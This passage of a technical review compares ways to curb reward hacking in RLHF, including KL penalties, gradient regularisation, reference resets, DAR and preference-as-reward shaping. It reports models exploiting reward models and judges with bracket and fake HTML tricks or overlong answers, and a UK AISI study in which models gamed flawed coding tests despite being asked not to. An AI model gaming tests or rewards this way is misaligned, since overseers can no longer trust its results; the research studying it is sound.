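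Quality can differ at the same KL partly because a policy can change in ways that have nothing to do with reward. If it replaces one common phrase with an equally good one, KL grows but quality stays the same. A small, well-aimed change can alter quality a great deal while adding little KL. In the sentiment experiment of the original DPO paper (Rafailov et al., 2023), DPO achieved a higher true reward than PPO at the same KL, even when PPO had direct access to the true reward.

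In the three-response example, policies at the same distance from the reference model can have very different true rewards. At a beta of 0.5, the optimal policy is 0.92 nats from the reference model and has a true reward of 0.06. A policy that instead gives the good answer 64% of the time, and leaves the relative odds of the other two unchanged, is also 0.92 nats away but has a true reward of 0.64. A third policy at the same distance favours the exploit, giving it 34% of the time, and has a true reward of −0.28.

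Policies with the same KL divergence from the reference policy can have very different chi-squared divergences. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL of 5.9 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 500. A policy that gives one particular response 31.5% of the time, when the reference policy gives it one time in a billion, has the same KL but a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million. A chi-squared penalty would therefore discourage the second policy far more than the first, which is useful if the rare response is an exploit.

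An f-divergence penalty cannot favour a good answer over an exploit when the reference model produces both equally often. Suppose the reference model gives each of them 5% of the time. A policy that raises the good answer to 50% and one that raises the exploit to 50% have the same density ratios, attached to different responses. KL, chi-squared and every other f-divergence therefore penalise the two policies equally.

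## Whether the penalty is needed, and what replaces it

An f-divergence penalty treats a good answer and an equally rare exploit alike, so researchers have recently tried removing the KL penalty, updating the reference model during training, or limiting something other than distance from that model. A fair comparison needs a reward that training can exploit, a separate judge of quality, and a well-tuned KL penalty as the baseline. Most published comparisons lack at least one of these.

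### Penalising steep gradients

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a penalty that does not involve the starting model. Gradient regularisation penalises the length of the gradient, the vector that shows how the expected proxy reward changes with each of the policy's weights. If J is the expected proxy reward and φ the weights, training maximises

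$$J(\phi)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\nabla J(\phi)\rVert^2,$$

where γ sets the strength. A long gradient means that small changes in the weights change the reward a lot. Picture two equally high peaks in the reward, one narrow and one broad. The gradient is zero at the top of both, but the narrow peak has steeper sides, so the penalty discourages training from climbing it.

Differentiating this penalty exactly is expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues estimate the result. They compute the gradient g of the training loss, which is minus J, then shift the weights a small distance ε along g and compute the gradient again, which gives g′. The update uses

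$$g+\gamma\,\frac{g'-g}{\varepsilon}.$$

Both gradients use the same sampled responses, so computing both adds little to the total time. In one test, a weight update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

The argument that flat regions keep the reward accurate assumes that very similar responses have similar true rewards. If the reward model gives two such responses very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. A policy on a narrow peak is likely to produce such pairs, because a slightly different response falls off the peak. Ackermann and colleagues prove that

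$$\text{excess loss}\;\ge\;2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P.$$

The excess loss is how much worse the reward model predicts preferences between the policy's own responses than the true reward would. P is the probability that two responses drawn from the policy lie within a distance δ of each other but differ by more than K in proxy reward. Their true rewards can differ by at most Lδ, which must be smaller than K. If Lδ is 0.1, K is 3 and P is 10%, the excess loss is at least 0.037. For comparison, random guessing has a total loss of 0.69. A second result is that, under further assumptions, a flatter peak lowers the upper limit on P.

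The proof covers only steep errors, but a reward can also be flat and wrong, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a preference for long answers that grows gradually with length would produce few steep pairs. If a policy gives the same exploit every time, none of its responses scores above the average, so its gradient is zero and the penalty no longer affects it. The proof also treats responses as points in a continuous space, scattered around an average in a bell curve. But text has no obvious measure of distance, and changing one digit can make a correct maths answer wrong.

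Some direct evidence supports the link between flatness and accuracy. When the team trained a small Qwen2.5 model to summarise Reddit posts, strong gradient regularisation reduced the reward model's loss on the policy's responses to below its starting value. They did not see this with a KL penalty.

### Results with a learned reward model

The main comparison used Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. Each starting model generated pairs of answers, and GPT-4.1-nano chose one answer from each pair. The team trained a reward model on those choices, then trained the policy with a version of GRPO. GPT-4.1-nano also compared the final answers with the dataset's reference answers. Every method used early stopping. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the team ran the whole process three times, with a new starting policy and reward model each time.

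The table gives win rates. "KL with resets" means that the team regularly replaced the reference model with the current policy.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B, run 1 | 1.5B, run 2 | 1.5B, run 3 | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8% | – | 20.6% | – | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | – | 21.7% | – | 44.2% |
| KL | 16.9% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 38.5% | 52.8% |
| KL with resets | 17.4% | 22.3% | 27.1% | 42.4% | 49.2% |
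| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 28.3% | 29.2% | 40.2% | 59.2% |

Here the KL penalty raised win rates by 4 to 9 points over training with no penalty, even though the runs without a penalty also used early stopping. In 2022, Gao and colleagues had found no such advantage over early stopping.

Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty in all five comparisons, by 1.6 to 6.4 points. Resets did slightly better than gradient regularisation in the third run, which had the strongest reward model. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that reward hacking is less of a problem with a strong reward model, which would leave gradient regularisation less to prevent. The KL result varied by up to 13 points between runs, while the three methods differed by at most 6 points within any run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

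The team tuned the KL baseline fairly thoroughly for the two smaller models, with five values of beta from 0.03 to 0.15. For the 3-billion-parameter model, where gradient regularisation had its largest lead, they tried only two values of beta and one of γ. They also added the standard KL estimate from TRL, a popular training library, to the loss. In TRL's GRPO code that estimate is k₃, which has the gradient of forward KL, so the baseline may have discouraged rare exploits less than a true reverse KL penalty would. GPT-4.1-nano both labelled the data and judged the results, so a policy that exploited the judge's mistaken preferences would have counted as a success.

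### Format rewards and a model as judge

Ackermann and colleagues also trained models on GSM8K maths problems with two kinds of reward. The first was rule-based and gave up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for following the required format. The second replaced the correctness rule with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was given the right answer and scored each response from 1 to 5, but a policy could earn undeserved high scores from it. The table shows true accuracy on test problems.

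| Method | 0.5B, rules | 1.5B, rules | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule-based reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points compared with no penalty. With the judge, the same penalty prevented a collapse in the larger model's accuracy, which otherwise fell from 37.5% to 1.9% as the policy learned to earn high scores. In the smaller model's runs, the unpenalised policy exploited the judge with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. Whether a KL penalty helps therefore depends heavily on how easily a policy can exploit the reward.

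Gradient regularisation did best in every column. With the rules, it earned slightly less format reward but was more accurate, whereas the unpenalised policy mostly optimised format. But the team used a beta of 0.05 throughout without tuning it for these tests, so a lighter penalty might have hurt performance less under the rules, and a heavier one might have protected better against errors by the judge. They did not test resets on this task.

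Improving the reward was an alternative to regularising the policy. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy reached about the same accuracy with a 4-billion-parameter judge and no penalty as it did with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge and gradient regularisation. Training took 88 and 84 minutes, respectively.

### Moving the reference model

Resets have a curious status in theory. At the exact optimum, each round of training multiplies every response's probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. After k rounds, each starting from the last round's policy, the result is

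$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which is the ordinary optimum with a penalty of β/k. In the example with three responses, four rounds at a beta of 1 would end at the optimum for 0.25, where the policy gives the exploit 84% of the time. On this reasoning, resets only weaken the penalty in stages.

Reference resets did much better than that in practice. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to label the training pairs and judge the results. They reset the reference every 200 steps. For the Pythia models, they tried four to six values of beta between 0.03 and 0.10 without resets, and four or five between 0.2 and 0.4 with resets.

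| Policy | Starting model | DPO | GRPO with KL | GRPO with KL and resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets raised the win rate by 8 to 16 points for three of the four models. At the point where the theory predicts the same policy with and without resets, the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold score was clearly higher with resets. Dividing beta by the round number while keeping the original reference recovered only part of the gain.

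Ackermann and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain to flatness. In a run with Pythia 1B, the gradient grew sharply after each reset. As it then shrank, the reward model's loss on the policy's responses fell too. The explanation is plausible, but the equivalence also assumes that training reaches the optimum in every round and that the penalty is reverse KL. Both assumptions may have been false, so the gain could have other causes.

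Gradient regularisation itself seems to have done worse than resets on summaries. The appendix reports single runs with Pythia 1B, the best of which scored 58.4%. If that figure is the same win rate, it is lower than the win rates for both the tuned KL penalty and resets.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, move the reference model only part of the way. PPO keeps the policy near two models at once. The KL penalty ties it to the starting model, while clipping limits how far each update can change a token's probability from its value under the latest version of the policy. As the latest version moves away from the starting model, fewer policies are close to both. He and colleagues argue that PPO then misses good policies far from the starting model that it could reach safely from the latest version.

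The picture somewhat exaggerates the restriction, because a large enough reward can outweigh a KL penalty at any distance from the reference model.

Their combined objective replaces the two mechanisms with a weighted average of two KL penalties:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[A(x,y)]-\beta\big(\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\big).$$

Here π₀ is the starting model, π_t is the latest version of the policy, and A is the reward minus the latest version's average reward for that prompt. Apart from a constant, the two penalties equal a single KL penalty whose reference model is proportional to π₀ᵅπ_t¹⁻ᵅ. With α at 0.1, this reference is close to the latest policy and moves with it.

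A short calculation shows where such training leads. Suppose each round reaches its exact optimum, and let x_t be a response's log density ratio relative to the starting model, leaving out terms that are the same for every response to the prompt. Then

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,x_t+\frac{r}{\beta},$$

which settles at r/(αβ). That is the ordinary KL optimum with a penalty of αβ. Once the policy stops changing, the penalty for moving away from its latest version disappears. The combined objective therefore changes the route and not the kind of destination, and an answer that the reward model overrates is just as attractive at the end. If α is zero, x_t grows without limit, as it does with endless resets.

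The experiments fit this account. At α = 0, He and colleagues saw reward hacking in the form of needlessly long answers, 8% of which never reached an end marker. Even a small tie to the starting model evidently helped.

Their practical method, dual-regularized advantage regression (DAR), samples responses from the latest policy and trains on them as if they were example answers, weighting each by (π₀/π_t)ᵅ·exp(A/β). It caps the weight at 20 to keep updates stable. In the main experiment, Qwen2-72B-Instruct scored Qwen2-7B's answers from 1 to 10, and GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's. The last column gives the mean result on the same three tasks with newer models: Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, Qwen3-32B for the reward and GPT-5.1 as the judge.

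| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean, newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.9% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| RLOO | 77.6% | 88.0% | 85.0% | 76.7% |
| GRPO | 83.0% | 86.9% | 85.5% | 75.2% |
| DAR | 98.3% | 93.2% | 85.8% | 82.6% |

DAR's lead was large on summaries and negligible on harmlessness. He et al. tried five or six penalty weights for each rival, but GRPO's final weight of 0.04 was the heaviest they tried, so a heavier one might have done better. In another test, with a reward model trained on human preferences, DAR beat its starting model 54.2% of the time after correcting for length, compared with 52.3% for RLOO.

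These gains are hard to credit to the moving reference alone. When the team optimised the same objective with ordinary policy gradients, the reward collapsed during training, so much of the gain depended on the regression method. Adding the second penalty to PPO raised its helpfulness win rate from 80.9% to 88.4%, or to 90.4% when PPO kept its clipping. This supports adding the second penalty but gives no reason to drop clipping. However, those runs used three times ordinary PPO's learning rate, and the model that supplied the reward also judged the results. In the plots where DAR reaches higher reward at lower KL, the KL is measured from the moving reference, which is naturally closer than the starting model.

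### Bounding the reward

Another option is to limit how much reward a single response can earn. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, noticed that several of their PPO runs went wrong once the proxy reward passed a certain level, about 6 in their main setting. Their method, preference as reward (PAR), replaces the reward model's score with

$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big),$$

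where y_ref is a response from the reference model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that a person would prefer the policy's response to the reference response. IPO uses a similar quantity for a similar reason. A response that scores 5 above the reference earns 0.993, and one that scores 10 above earns 0.99995, so the policy gains almost nothing by pursuing extreme scores.

In the example with three responses, this change helps but does not prevent reward hacking. With the plain answer as the reference, the proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88. The exploit's lead over the good answer shrinks from 1 to 0.15, while the good answer's lead over the plain one shrinks less, from 1 to 0.23. The highest true reward across all values of beta rises from 0.144 to about 0.215. But the exploit still has the highest proxy reward, and at a beta of 0.05 the optimal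 policy gives it 67% of the time.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on UltraFeedback and compared several ways of changing the reward or the reward model. DeepSeek-V3 judged the trained models' answers on AlpacaEval 2 against the starting model's. The table gives length-controlled win rates after one pass through the data and at the checkpoint with the best win rate on a separate test set.

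| Method | After one pass | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged reward | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipping to one standard deviation around a running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred reward | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Averaging the weights of five reward models (WARM) | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

At their best checkpoints, all the methods were about equally good. With PAR, quality stayed high for longer, including through a second pass in which WARM and rescaling both declined. This would help a developer who cannot judge quality often during training. Like PAR, the log-sigmoid has an upper limit, but quality still declined with it, so an upper limit alone does not prevent decline.

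PAR is also less of a replacement for the KL penalty than it first appears, because these runs kept the penalty. Only the ratio of reward to beta matters at the optimum, so squeezing scores of around 6 into the range from 0 to 1 makes the penalty heavier relative to the reward, unless the developer reduces beta to match. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum does little besides shrink the scores, and it did nearly as well as PAR over one pass. In a separate test with the original reward, Fu and colleagues raised the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1, which also reduced the decline.

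Part of the collapse may have come from PPO itself. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and Fu and colleagues found that large rewards destabilised it. GRPO has no critic, and in their setting it showed no reward hacking even with the unchanged reward.

### Dropping KL when answers can be checked

Many reasoning models now learn from tasks with automatic checks, such as maths problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. The usual case for the penalty is weaker here, because a learned reward model can lose accuracy as the policy moves away from its starting model, whereas a rule that compares a final answer with the correct one does not. The policy may also need to move a long way to learn extended reasoning, and a heavy penalty slows it down, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

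He and colleagues cite DAPO, a 2025 recipe for training reasoning models, as an example that omits reference regularisation on such tasks. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 also removed the KL penalty, but the developers of Kimi K2 kept it for stability.

An automatic check is still a proxy if it can accept a wrong answer. In June 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported experiments on programming tasks with flawed tests. The researchers told the models about the flaws and asked them not to exploit the tests. They chose problems that the models solved less than 2% of the time and rewarded the models for passing the tests. They trained with a version of DAPO, either without a KL penalty or with one at a beta of 0.02. Olmo-3-32b and Qwen-2.5-32b both learned to exploit the tests with and without the penalty,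 in three runs of each kind for Olmo and one of each for Qwen. The penalty also made the models' written reasoning a less faithful account of what they were doing.

With beta this low, the penalty was unlikely to prevent exploitation. If passing the tests earned a reward of 1, the closed-form optimum would multiply the odds of a passing response by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. The prompt also described the flaws, so exploiting them was probably not very rare under the reference model. A much heavier penalty might have reduced the exploitation, but it would also have made it harder for the model to learn to solve the problems. The setting was deliberately extreme, in that honest attempts almost never earned a reward and the same three exploits worked on every problem. The result shows that a light KL penalty does not reliably prevent a model from exploiting flawed tests, but it does not show how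 often such exploitation occurs in commercial training.

The developers of the most capable proprietary models have mostly not disclosed whether they use KL penalties. Partly for this reason, UK AISI could not estimate how likely its findings are to apply to those models.
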